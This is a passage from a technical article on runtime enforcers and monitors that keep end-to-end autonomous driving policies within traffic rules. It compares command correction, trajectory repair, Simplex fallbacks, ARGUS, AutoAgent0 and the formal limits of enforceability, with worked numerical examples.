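where *g_s* is the wheel angle at full steering. If *A* is 4 m/s², *L* is 2.9 meters and *g_s* is 0.6 radians, the limit is 0.77 at 18 km/h but only 0.10 at 50 km/h. A minimum value keeps the limit from falling so low that the car can no longer steer.

### Finding the nearest command in two dimensions

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write the search for the permitted command nearest to the policy's proposal (*u*₀, *s*₀) as a quadratic program, which is a problem of minimizing a squared quantity under linear limits:

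minimize ½[(*u* − *u*₀)² + (*s* − *s*₀)²], subject to every active limit

The guard's correction looks more complicated than M4PC's but works the same way. Each rule limits *u* or *s* alone, so the permitted commands form a rectangle. The guard can therefore correct the two numbers separately, without optimization software, by lowering *u* to the smallest limit that applies and bringing *s* within the steering range. For example, if the policy proposes *u* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3 at 50 km/h, with a red light 25 meters away and an obstacle limit of 0.4, the red-light limit of −0.33 is the lower of the two, so the guard sends *u* = −0.33 and *s* = 0.10.

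A quadratic program would be more useful if a rule linked braking with steering. Tires have limited grip for both, so a car that brakes hard has less left for turning. Braking at 8 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² requires about 8.9 m/s² in total, which a dry road may provide but a wet one won't. The guard's rules would permit that combination because they check each value separately. Anti-lock brakes and stability control would help in a real car, but the stopping distance would still be longer than the guard assumes.

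With the rectangle, the allowed set is never empty, because all four limits on *u* are upper limits and none goes below −1, so full braking is always permitted. In M4PC, the braking and acceleration rules can contradict each other, leaving no allowed command.

### Braking for an uncertain red light

The guard scales its red-light limit with its confidence in the detection. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues don't publish the exact formula, although the choice of formula matters a lot.

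One possibility is to multiply the limit by the detection confidence. At 25 meters and 50 percent confidence, the limit of −0.33 becomes about −0.16. If the confidence stays at 50 percent as the car approaches, the car reaches the end of the available distance at about 25 km/h and stops about 7 meters beyond it, compared with about 2 meters at full confidence. A buffer large enough for a confident detection may therefore be too small for an uncertain one.

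Multiplication also makes the throttle limit very low when confidence is very low. At zero confidence, it prohibits any throttle even though the guard has found no red light. An implementation would need to ignore the rule below some minimum confidence.

The guard could also blend the red-light limit with 1, the value for no restriction, weighting them by its confidence that the light is red. At 50 percent confidence and 25 meters, the result is 0.5 × (−0.33) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.34, which lets the car keep accelerating toward a light that has an even chance of being red. The guard wouldn't brake at 25 meters until its confidence exceeded about 75 percent.

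With either formula, a 50% chance of a red light produces half the full restriction, but a car that brakes half as hard as it needs to will usually end up in the junction. It would be safer to use confidence only to decide when to start braking. If the light might still be red when the car reaches the last point where it can brake comfortably, the enforcer should brake hard enough to stop, and release the brakes if the light turns out to be green.

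### Rules that force the car to accelerate

The guard's rules can only reduce *u*. If the guard misses a pedestrian the policy has detected, the pedestrian limit stays inactive and the policy's braking command passes through unchanged. The RSS library follows the same principle. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, it restricts movement in the dangerous direction, starts no evasive maneuvers, and leaves the policy free to brake harder.

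M4PC's rules 3, 4 and 6, which require acceleration, can replace braking with throttle. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing 8 meters ahead while the car has a green light. The policy detects the pedestrian and brakes at −0.8, but UniAD misses them. Because the light is green and the lane appears clear, M4PC applies rule 4 and changes the command to 0.25, which drives the car toward the pedestrian.

This can happen even when the scene graph is perfect. Rule 4 treats the lane as clear if nothing is within 10 meters, but a car at 50 km/h needs about 16 meters to stop. If the policy starts to brake for a pedestrian 20 meters away, rule 4 replaces the braking with throttle until the car is 10 meters from the person, and only then lets the policy brake. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h, although it would have stopped in time without M4PC. Rule 4 also ignores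 a pedestrian who is about to step off the curb, because it checks only the car's own lane.

Below about 38 km/h, a car can still stop within 10 meters, which may be why this fault did not dominate the tests by Toledo and colleagues. With accurate scene graphs, M4PC reduced Interfuser's collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. But a rule like this shouldn't be used on faster roads.

The acceleration rules can still help a hesitant policy, and stopping isn't always safe, for example on a railroad crossing. If a developer wants the enforcer to get the car moving, the rule should apply only when the car has been standing still for some time and the policy isn't commanding the brake, because a policy that is braking may have detected something the enforcer hasn't. The rule should also use a low throttle for a short period and require a separate obstacle check, such as radar.

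### A timed supervisor for parking

*Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design that uses neither permitted ranges nor projection. The researchers started with a trained network that parks a car in CARLA using four cameras, examined its failures, and wrote a supervisor with a fixed response to each. The supervisor is a state machine that runs ten times a second and uses the car's position, its speed and the network's command.

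| Situation | Fixed response |
|---|---|
| The car reaches 7.5 km/h | Cut the throttle |
| The car stays below 2 km/h for 2.1 seconds with almost no throttle or brake | Apply a throttle of 0.3 for 1 second |
| The car is within 7.5 cm of the target position along the parking axis | Brake at 0.9 for 2.1 seconds |
| The car is about to leave the parking lot | Brake at 0.3 for 0.4 seconds, then reverse with the steering turned for 2.5 seconds |

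The timers let the supervisor wait to see whether a stall resolves itself and carry out a short sequence of actions at the edge of the lot, neither of which M4PC can do. In one group of failures, the network lost track of the target space and drove out of the lot. Reversing brought the space back into view, and the network could then finish parking by itself.

Gao and colleagues tested parking in 16 spaces from six starting positions, with four attempts for each combination. The network alone parked correctly in 327 of 384 attempts (85.2 percent), compared with 375 (97.7 percent) with the supervisor. Collisions fell from 2.9 to 1.0 percent of attempts. The supervisor's success rate dropped to 89.8 percent without the boundary rule, 91.9 percent without the speed limit, and 93.5 percent without the braking at the target.

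Setting a fixed speed limit also involves a tradeoff between success rate and time. At 5 km/h, the success rate was the same as at 7.5 km/h, but successful attempts took 25.5 seconds on average instead of 21.3. At 12.5 km/h, they took 18.4 seconds, but the success rate fell to 94.0 percent.

These results come from a single simulated parking lot, and the supervisor's design fits that lot closely. The network had not trained on the 16 test spaces, but Gao and colleagues had seen it fail at some of them before they wrote the rules, and those spaces account for much of the improvement. The boundary rule contains a coordinate from the simulator's map, and a real car would have to estimate its position to within a few centimeters for the 7.5 cm rule to work. The study shows that a few simple rules can repair known, repeated faults, but it can't show how the supervisor would handle new ones. Gao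 and colleagues do not claim that the supervisor guarantees safety or that the results carry over to other lots.

The supervisor can also force the car to move by applying throttle or reversing for 2.5 seconds, but none of its published conditions checks for a person or another car first. That is a serious omission for a real parking lot, where people often walk behind cars.

Some of the remaining failures came from conflicts between the supervisor and the network. On a clear path, the network's commands and the supervisor's speed rule sometimes made the car alternate between throttle and brake until the 30-second limit ran out. If the network drove far past its target, the supervisor kept the car in the lot but had no rule to stop it from parking in the wrong space.

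### What a corrected command cannot do

A command enforcer can hold a car behind a double-parked truck, but it can't find a way around it. In some of the Interfuser tests, an object got stuck in front of the car. The original policy crept forward, hit the object and continued along the route, while M4PC kept the car stopped. Toledo and colleagues consider stopping safer and leave it to the planner to free the car. That division of work is sensible, but M4PC doesn't signal the planner when it overrides a command, so nothing prompts the planner to look for another path.

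The missing feedback can also cause problems when the enforcer stops overriding the driving system. Many driving systems use a speed controller that adds more throttle the longer the car stays below its target speed. If an enforcer holds such a car at a red light while the policy's target speed is still above zero, the controller keeps increasing its throttle command, and the car may surge forward when the light turns green. The usual remedy is to send the corrected command back to the controller so that it stops adding throttle. This requires access to the inside of the driving system, so a black-box enforcer can only limit how quickly the throttle rises after it releases the car.

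Single corrections also can't produce a whole maneuver. To pass the truck, the car has to check the oncoming lane, steer out, accelerate and return, and the right command at each point depends on what comes next. Braking is safe before the car pulls out but may be the worst choice when it is halfway past the truck with traffic approaching. Toledo gives right-of-way negotiation as an example of what M4PC's single-moment rules can't correct. The parking supervisor can perform a sequence, but only one that its developers wrote in advance.

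Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guard can't create a safe path that the planner never proposed. When TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and avoided a collision, but the car stayed there until the route timed out. *AutoAgent0* includes a recovery planner because of this limit.

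## Repairing the planned trajectory or handing over control

To get a car around a double-parked truck, an enforcer can either rewrite the policy's planned trajectory and let the existing control module follow the new version, or set the plan aside and temporarily hand control to a fallback controller, a simpler and more cautious driving program.

### REDriver's repair, step by step

REDriver rewrites the plan. Sun and colleagues demonstrate this on the earlier red-light example, in which the plan takes the car over a stop line 44 meters ahead while the light is red. They set REDriver to intervene when the plan's robustness, its margin from breaking the rule, falls below 10.

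REDriver first finds the earliest waypoint with too little margin, meaning a robustness below 10. The robustness starts at 42 and first drops below 10 at the 6-second waypoint, where it is 6.15, so REDriver changes that waypoint.

It then decides what to change about it. For each variable, such as speed or distance to the line, REDriver calculates a gradient, which is the change in robustness for a small change in that variable. Robustness is built from minimums and maximums, which are hard to differentiate, so REDriver replaces them with smooth approximations. The one for the maximum is

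max(*x*₁, …, *x_m*) ≈ (1/*a*) ln(e^(*a x*₁) + … + e^(*a x_m*))

with *a* = 10. For two values of 6.15, it gives 6.22. A larger *a* would bring it closer to the true maximum.

In the example, the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction are equal, so they share the effect and each has a gradient of 0.5. The gradient for speed is only 0.00000008. REDriver changes the variable with the largest gradient among those the car can control, which excludes the color of the light.

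The last step sets the size of the change. The robustness is 3.85 below the threshold of 10, and 3.85 / 0.5 = 7.7, so REDriver moves the waypoint back by 7.7 meters, from 35.85 to 28.15. This raises the robustness up to that point to 13.85. A move of 3.85 meters would have been enough, but the calculation included only one of the two distances that increase when the car is moved back.

A change can also be too large. If a rule requires a speed between 10 and 100 and the car is doing 8, going faster helps, but a jump to 103 breaks the rule by 3 instead of 2. When a change lowers the robustness, REDriver halves the change until the robustness rises.

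### Checking the repaired plan

REDriver leaves all the other waypoints where they were:

| Time | Original position | Repaired position | Average speed since the last waypoint, repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 13.34 m | 13.34 m | 6.7 m/s |
| 4 s | 24.83 m | 24.83 m | 5.7 m/s |
| 6 s | 35.85 m | 28.15 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 8 s | 44.75 m | 44.75 m | 8.3 m/s |

At 8 seconds the car is still 0.75 meters past the line and the light is still red, so the repaired plan breaks the same rule as the original.

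The repaired trajectory is also almost impossible to drive. The car would have to brake almost to a standstill and then cover 16.6 meters in two seconds. From a standstill, that requires an acceleration of 8.3 m/s², which few cars can manage, and the car would cross the line at about 60 km/h. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that REDriver ignores the connections between variables such as position and speed. They say that including these connections would require a physical model that amounts to rebuilding the planning module.

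Real plans have hundreds of waypoints, and in the tests by Sun and colleagues the average change was less than 1 meter, but even that can be a lot. If waypoints are 0.2 seconds apart and one is moved back by 1 meter, the car would have to drive 5 m/s slower for 0.2 seconds and then 5 m/s faster for the next 0.2. No car can do that, so its actual motion depends on how the control module smooths out the change.

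Compliance therefore depends on REDriver checking and repairing each new plan that Apollo produces as the car moves. A changed waypoint six seconds ahead probably has little effect on the current command. The repair starts to matter when the changed waypoint is close, and with a threshold of 10, REDriver changes only waypoints within 12 meters of the line. That is enough for the car in the example to stop from about 5 m/s, but a car at 50 km/h needs 16 meters even with hard braking.

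The threshold of 10 is only for illustration, since it would also make REDriver pull cars back from green lights. At 0.9, one of the thresholds in the experiments, REDriver would select the 8-second waypoint, the one that breaks the rule. But at that waypoint the equality *light* = red keeps the robustness at 0, and by the published formulas nearly all of the gradient is with respect to the color of the light. The gradients for everything the car can control are close to zero, so they give little guidance on what to change.

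A developer who uses this method should check the whole repaired plan against the rule again and check that the car can drive it. In the example, a good repair would be to brake at only 0.8 m/s² from the 4-second waypoint, which would stop the car one meter before the line. At 8 seconds the car would be at 40.1 meters, still moving at 2.2 m/s. But this repair changes every waypoint after the fourth second, which REDriver does not do.

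### Finding out whether a lawful repair exists

In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) keep the original plan up to a chosen moment and replace everything after it. They call the car's state at that moment the cut-off state.

Two times determine the cut-off. The time-to-violation is the first moment at which the plan breaks the rule. The time-to-comply is the last moment before the violation at which the car can still avoid it. In the red-light example, checked in steps of two seconds, the time-to-violation is 8 seconds. At 6 seconds the car is 8.15 meters from the line, moving at 5.09 m/s, and can still stop in time by slowing at 1.6 m/s², so the time-to-comply is 6 seconds.

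The method then uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) to find a way for the car to obey the rule. A logic solver treats the rule as a set of true-or-false statements and searches for a combination of truth values that satisfies it. A second component checks whether the car can physically achieve that combination. If it can't, the logic solver tries another.

Suppose the rule is "the light is not red, or the car is behind the line, or the car is turning right". At 8 seconds the plan fails all three conditions. The car can't change the light, so it can either stay behind the line or turn right. Turning right would take the car off its route, so it is better to try staying behind the line first. The number of combinations grows quickly with many rules and vehicles, and Lin and colleagues use predicted robustness values to guide the search.

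Reachability analysis calculates all the states the car can reach at each time step while obeying the rule. In the example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from the 6-second waypoint stops at about 37.5 meters, and the rule forbids it from going beyond 44, so the permitted positions at 8 seconds run from 37.5 to 44 meters. If the car had been only one meter from the line at the same speed, it could not have stopped in time, and no positions would have been permitted.

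An optimizer then picks the best trajectory that stays inside these sets. The trajectory has to obey a model of the vehicle's motion and start exactly from the cut-off state, so it can't have the sudden jump seen in REDriver's repaired plan. If an implementation overestimates the sets instead of calculating them exactly, which is worth checking, an empty set still proves that no repair exists, but a nonempty set doesn't prove that one does.

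Lin and colleagues cut the plan as late as possible. They argue that this leaves fewer constraints to solve and more time to react, and that designers prefer safety systems to intervene late. But a late cut makes the correction harsher. In the example, stopping at the line requires about 0.8 m/s² from the 4-second waypoint and twice that from the 6-second one. A late cut also leaves no room for a wrong forecast, such as a light that turns red a second early. On the road, a developer should subtract a margin from the time-to-comply.

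Lin and colleagues chose to repair the planned trajectory rather than plan a new one, partly to save computing time and partly because a car that keeps changing its whole plan can confuse other road users. They tested the method in simulators and, with the stop-line rule described earlier, on a real vehicle. They also report that the computation is faster in more critical situations, when there is the least time to spare, because fewer possible repairs are left to search.

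The method needs only the output from the planner, so a developer could in principle add it to an end-to-end policy that produces a trajectory. It also needs a lane map, forecasts of other vehicles and a model of the car. If the car can no longer comply with the rules from any point in the plan, the method cannot repair the trajectory, and the enforcer needs another way to respond.

### The Simplex architecture

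The usual response is to hand control to a simpler controller. Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. A capable controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal driving, and a monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers can verify when the system approaches an unsafe state.

The monitor has to switch to the simple fallback controller while that controller can still succeed. If the fallback controller can only brake, the monitor must switch while the distance to the obstacle is greater than the car's stopping distance plus the distance the car travels between two checks. A more capable fallback controller, such as one that can steer around the obstacle, would allow a later switch but be harder to verify.

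The monitor also needs a condition for returning control to the driving policy. If it does so as soon as the car is safe, the policy may repeat the action that caused the takeover. Recent designs differ in how they handle this.

### ARGUS: taking over after repeated warnings

*ARGUS*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, describes a takeover system for end-to-end policies. The system builds its own overhead view of the scene from the car's cameras and checks each trajectory the policy produces for collisions, missed stop signals and stalls.

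To detect collision hazards, ARGUS predicts the motion of the car and everything around it for the next three seconds. It represents each road user as a box and enlarges the boxes to allow for errors, up to 130 percent of actual size for the car itself and 200 percent for other vehicles. If two boxes overlap, ARGUS compares the predicted time of the collision with its previous prediction. If the collision has moved further into the future, the policy is already reacting, so ARGUS does not count a hazard.

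ARGUS represents a stop sign as a virtual 3-by-3-meter box on the lane. It treats a trajectory as a hazard if the car would pass through the box without slowing to 0.1 m/s. ARGUS deletes the box once the car has stopped inside it, which records the stop. M4PC's rules keep no such record. ARGUS counts the car as stalled whenever it is slower than 0.1 m/s outside such a box, even if it is waiting in an ordinary traffic queue.

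ARGUS takes over only after repeated warnings. For collisions and for stop signals, it keeps the last five results and takes over when at least four are warnings. For a stall, every stored result must be a warning. Wang and colleagues write that the number of warnings must "exceed" the threshold, but some of the settings they tested could then never trigger a takeover, so they presumably mean "reach".

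Four results take 0.2 seconds at the simulator's 20 frames a second, but they could take much longer on the road. In the tests, UniAD, one of the policies ARGUS supervised, needed 535 milliseconds per trajectory, and the monitor needed about 365 milliseconds per check. A simulator can wait for slow software, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 30 meters in the 2.1 seconds UniAD needs to produce four trajectories.

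After a takeover, ARGUS drives the car itself. If the way is blocked, it draws a smooth curve to the next point on the route, divides the area into 1-meter cells, marks only those occupied by fixed obstacles or road edges as blocked, and searches for a path through the rest. This lets it pass a parked vehicle that would stop a command enforcer. In one test, UniAD stood still behind a parked car until ARGUS changed lanes and drove around it. The published algorithm does not prevent the path from crossing a solid line or using the oncoming lane, so a developer would have to add those rules.

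For speed, ARGUS uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle:

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, and *s*\* the target gap, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in. ARGUS treats pedestrians, obstacles and stop-sign boxes in the car's way as vehicles ahead, calculates a speed for each, and uses the lowest.

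ARGUS sets *a* to 11 m/s² and the braking rate in *s*\* to 20 m/s², both more than ordinary tires can deliver on a dry road. It sets *v*₀ to 0.72 times the speed limit. If ARGUS takes over a car driving at the limit on an empty road, the formula gives an acceleration of 11 × (1 − (1/0.72)⁴), or about −30 m/s². A false alarm in that situation would therefore make the car brake as hard as it can.

The formula also includes a minimum gap of 4 meters. If this gap applied to a stop-sign box, the car would stop 4 meters short of the area in which a stop counts. The code presumably makes an exception, and anyone who reimplements ARGUS will need one too.

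While ARGUS drives, it keeps checking the trajectories that the policy produces. It returns control after 20 results in a row without a hazard, which takes one second in the simulator and almost 11 seconds at UniAD's real pace. On ten routes, UniAD's driving score was 83.6 with this setting, 75.2 when ARGUS waited for 10 clean results, and 79.7 when it waited for 40. Ten routes are too few to establish the best value, but the comparison suggests that returning control too early lowers the score.

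### Synergistic Simplex: letting the two sides talk

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a simple lidar program looks for solid objects that the policy has missed and stops the car if it finds one. The program doesn't use a neural network, so engineers can work out when it is certain to detect an object. To guarantee detection at a distance *x*, the object's height must be at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program.

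This detection range sets a safe speed. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 meters, an object half a meter high is certain to be detected within 30 meters. With comfortable braking at 3 m/s², a system delay of 0.3 seconds and a lidar reading every half second, the car can stop within 30 meters from about 40 km/h. Above that speed, stopping in time is not guaranteed for objects of this height.

Perception Simplex stops too often because it doesn't identify which lane an object is in. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets the lidar program use the lane markings that the driving policy detects. The program brakes for an object in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. It can also report an object that the policy missed and request a new plan, and it overrides the policy only if the new plan is also unsafe. It checks each new action the same way, so the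 policy regains control as soon as it produces a safe one.

In CARLA, Bansal and colleagues tested the first link with a parked obstacle and the TransFuser++ policy. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the policy's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. Each system drove ten times in each setting.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
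|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops, although a completed route took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither Simplex version finished the route, because the test ended once the car stopped.

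TransFuser++ can't accept instructions to replan, so Bansal and colleagues tested the second link separately in another simulator, nuPlan, and ran no experiment that combined the two links. In nuPlan, the car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. This figure doesn't show how much the link contributed, because they give no result for the same planner without it and the successes came when the planner happened to start a lane change early enough.

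The lane information also creates a new way to fail. If the policy misses an object in the car's lane and also places the lane markings one lane too far to the left, Synergistic Simplex may assign the object to the next lane and only release the throttle, where Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues show that the risk is higher when both detections fail, and their guarantee excludes that case. They consider lane detection independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. But in an end-to-end network, both may depend on the same internal features, and glare or a dirty camera could degrade both at once.

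The design also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it suits a divided highway better than a junction with crossing traffic.

### AutoAgent0: a recovery planner with a language model

*AutoAgent0* describes a fallback in which a checker scores each path the policy proposes for collisions, time to collision, staying on the road and in the lane, and progress. The checker also rejects paths when the car has been blocked for a long time. None of these criteria is a traffic-light rule, so a developer who wants to enforce red lights should confirm that the checker includes one or add it.

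If no path passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, chooses a maneuver from a fixed list that includes braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle on one side and reversing. Ordinary code turns the choice into a path with a specific speed, sideways shift and duration, and the checker applies the same test to it as to the policy's own paths. If the path fails, the model receives the reason and can adjust the maneuver or choose another. The model never controls the car directly. Control returns to the policy as soon as one of the policy's paths passes, without a waiting period like that of ARGUS.

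The main tests used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with unusual scenes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the vision-language model. The following comparison uses SparseDriveV2 as the driving policy.

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker and a simple, cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Also with corrected scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 |
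| Also with the recovery planner | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with ground truth for the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker prevented most collisions even with a simple fallback, but the car then completed slightly fewer routes. Better scene information improved both measures. The recovery planner got more cars to their destination, but collisions nearly tripled compared with the simple fallback, because a car is more likely to hit something while passing an obstacle than while stopped. For a robotaxi operator, 9 more successful routes in 100 may not be worth about 10 more collisions. In this comparison, the benchmark counts collisions without separating a scraped barrier from an injured pedestrian, so the table isn't enough to decide whether the extra routes justify the extra collisions.

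Route completion depends heavily on the choice of maneuver. When the system picked maneuvers at random, it completed 73.0 percent of routes, fewer than with the simple fallback. When the language model chose without feedback from the checker, the system completed about 77 percent, even when the model could try three times. Feedback raised completion to 83.4 percent, though about a third of the recovery attempts still failed.

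Some of the improvement comes from better perception. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while AutoAgent0 adds lidar, the detector from another policy called BridgeDrive, and newly trained modules for pedestrians and obstacles. BridgeDrive alone had a driving score of 86.8, compared with 80.0 for SparseDriveV2 supervised by AutoAgent0. Supervising BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 raised its driving score only to 88.7, though successful routes increased from 85.0 to 90.3 percent. If an operator can replace a weak policy, doing so may improve driving more than supervising it.

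AutoAgent0 still did much better than methods that mainly brake. Across 160 of the routes, SparseDriveV2's success rate was 63.8 percent alone, 55.6 percent with braking based on the RSS distance model, and 83.8 percent with AutoAgent0. In NavSafe-∞, a more realistic-looking simulator, AutoAgent0 raised the same policy's success rate from 48.8 to 63.6 percent but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

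The main practical limit is that the language model takes on the order of seconds to make a recovery decision, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 meters every second. The model can help a car that is already stopped behind an obstacle, but it is too slow to respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road, so a faster program has to brake first.

### When another driver has to give way

Whether some maneuvers are lawful depends on what another driver does. *CARVE* (2026) deals with those that become lawful if the other driver yields slightly.

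Suppose a car wants to merge at 36 km/h, and the next vehicle in that lane is 20 meters behind it at 50 km/h. The rule requires a gap of 10 meters. If the enforcer predicts that the other vehicle will keep its speed, the gap falls below 10 meters after 2.6 seconds and the enforcer rejects the merge. But the other driver can keep the gap from falling below 10 meters by slowing at only 0.76 m/s², about as much as a car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. In dense traffic, an enforcer that never allows for other drivers slowing down may keep the car waiting indefinitely.

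The other driver may not slow down, so an enforcer that permits the merge should keep a way out, such as room for the car to stay in its own lane, until it measures that the other vehicle is slowing. It also needs a limit on how hard the merge may make others brake, because a driver who has to brake at 4 m/s² has been cut off, whatever the final gap. Where the law forbids hindering traffic with priority, as the Chinese rule on turning right at a red light does, a developer needs legal advice on whether making that traffic yield even slightly counts as hindering it.

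### Choosing between them

The choice depends on what the enforcer can access, how much time it has and whether the car needs a different path.

| Method | What it needs | Time | Can it go around an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the command | Final command and scene information | Very little | No |
| Moving a waypoint (REDriver) | Plan and traffic forecast | Under 12 ms per check | Hardly |
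| Repair by search (Lin and colleagues) | Plan, forecast, lane map and vehicle model | Must finish before the time-to-comply | Yes, within the length of the plan |
| Fallback that brakes (Perception Simplex) | Independent obstacle detection | Very little | No |
| ARGUS | Plan and its own view of the scene | Several checks in a row | Yes, around fixed obstacles |
| AutoAgent0 | Plan, its own view of the scene and a language model | Seconds | Yes, with the maneuvers on its list |

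If the driving policy exposes only its commands, there is no planned trajectory to repair, and the remaining options are to correct the command or hand over to a fallback controller with its own perception. If the plan is available and the violation is several seconds away, repair is preferable because the car keeps to its route and slows smoothly. Handing over makes more sense when the policy's plans are repeatedly wrong, since each repair would start from another bad plan.

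A developer can combine the methods by giving the slower ones a deadline. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a red light 60 meters away, and the plan doesn't stop for it. A comfortable stop has to begin 36 meters from the line, a point the car reaches in 1.7 seconds. The enforcer can spend that time searching for a repair. If it has found none by then, it should brake comfortably and continue the search while the car slows. If a fault delays this braking, hard braking has to begin 16 meters from the line, 3.1 seconds after the light was detected. The program that applies the brakes at that point should not depend on the planner, the repair software or the language model, because any of them may have failed.

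## What an enforcer can and cannot guarantee

Toledo and colleagues guarantee only that M4PC's corrected command meets every postcondition active at that moment. As in the earlier example of the 10-meter stop-sign rule, a car at 50 km/h can receive only compliant commands and still pass the sign without stopping.

In simulation, with ground truth for the scene, TCP under M4PC still averaged 0.12 stop-sign infractions per route, and Pylot averaged 0.38 red-light infractions. These infractions do not necessarily mean that the guarantee failed. A buyer who wants to know whether the car will stop at the line needs a different guarantee about the car's motion over time.

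### Safety and liveness

In *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues distinguish safety from liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as entering a junction on red. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as proceeding through the junction. "Safety" is a technical term here. They point out that "stay in lane at all times" is a safety property, even though changing lanes is often acceptable.

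A car breaks a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. No finite recording can prove that a car has violated a liveness property, such as eventually proceeding at a green light, because a car that has waited for ten minutes might still move in the eleventh.

An enforcer that guarantees only safety properties, such as "never enter on red", doesn't guarantee that the car will reach its destination, because a parked car also satisfies that rule.

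Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the rule is "cross the line within 10 seconds of the light turning green", a car that hasn't crossed when the tenth second ends has broken it. But an enforcer may still be unable to make the car comply.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program just before it breaks a policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor checks one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a statement about many runs. For example, an enforcer in a single car can't directly guarantee that a fleet runs fewer red lights than human drivers do. The monitor also has to act on what has already happened, not on what will happen later, and it needs a definite moment at which to act.

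Schneider notes that this result does not materially change if the enforcer replaces a forbidden step with an acceptable one instead of halting the system. M4PC replaces driving commands in this way.

Edit automata, a model by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, can enforce more rules because they can hold back a program's actions and release them later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example from software agents that make payments, where every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. A monitor that has to decide on the payment immediately can't enforce this rule, because it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that would have been.

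*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor controls from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce the safety property "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block every login until the time is up. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", which is also a safety property, because it can neither produce the delivery nor stop the clock.

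An enforcer controls the throttle, brakes and steering, but it can only observe the time, the traffic light and other road users, not control them. It can enforce "stay stopped for one second at a stop sign" because that depends only on the brakes and throttle. It can't enforce "cross within 10 seconds of green", since another vehicle may be in the way.

Unlike the monitor in that example, a driving enforcer can produce some of the actions a rule requires, such as braking, so it can meet some deadlines, depending on the road. REDriver's red-light formula requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 m/s within three seconds. A delay of 0.3 seconds leaves 2.7 seconds to brake. Braking at 8 m/s², the car can meet the deadline from speeds up to about 80 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the limit is about 41 km/h.

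### Why a car is harder than a program

A program monitor can always block an action. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking can never break a safety rule that the program has kept so far. A moving car has no equivalent command, because it keeps rolling even with no throttle and no brake.

An enforcer can't hold back motion and release it later, either. Suppose the rule is that a car entering a junction must eventually leave it, so that it doesn't block cross traffic. This rule has the same form as the payment rule, but the car has to enter before it can leave. The developer has to use a stricter rule, such as "enter only if there is room on the far side", and even then another vehicle may take the space first.

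The enforcer also cannot control what other road users or traffic lights do. If a light turns red when a car is 5 meters from the line at 50 km/h, no command will prevent the car from entering on red. The car commits the violation, but the cause is an event outside the enforcer's control.

The solution is again a stricter rule that keeps the car out of situations where such an event would force a violation. Schneider shows that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but may stop some runs that the original allows. A driving enforcer with a stricter rule may therefore brake for dangers that never materialize.

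Monitors are also easier to combine for programs than for cars. Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce all of their policies, since any of them can halt the program and halting breaks none of the policies. Stopping a car, however, can break a rule. Suppose a stop line comes so soon after a railroad crossing that a car waiting at the line still has its rear on the tracks. One enforcer can guarantee that the car never passes the line on red, and another can guarantee that it never stops on the tracks. If the light turns red when the car is already on the tracks, no command satisfies both rules.

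### The condition for a lasting guarantee

To get a guarantee for a whole drive from checks at single moments, the developer needs a set *S* of permitted states. A state is everything the rule depends on, such as the car's speed, its distance to the line and the color of the light. No state in *S* may break the rule, and *S* must meet this condition:

for every state *x* in *S*, there is a permitted command *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *S* for every *w* in *W*

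Here *f* gives the state at the next check, and *W* contains everything the environment might do before then, such as changing the light. The formula means that every permitted state has at least one permitted command that leads to another permitted state, whatever the environment does within the assumed limits.

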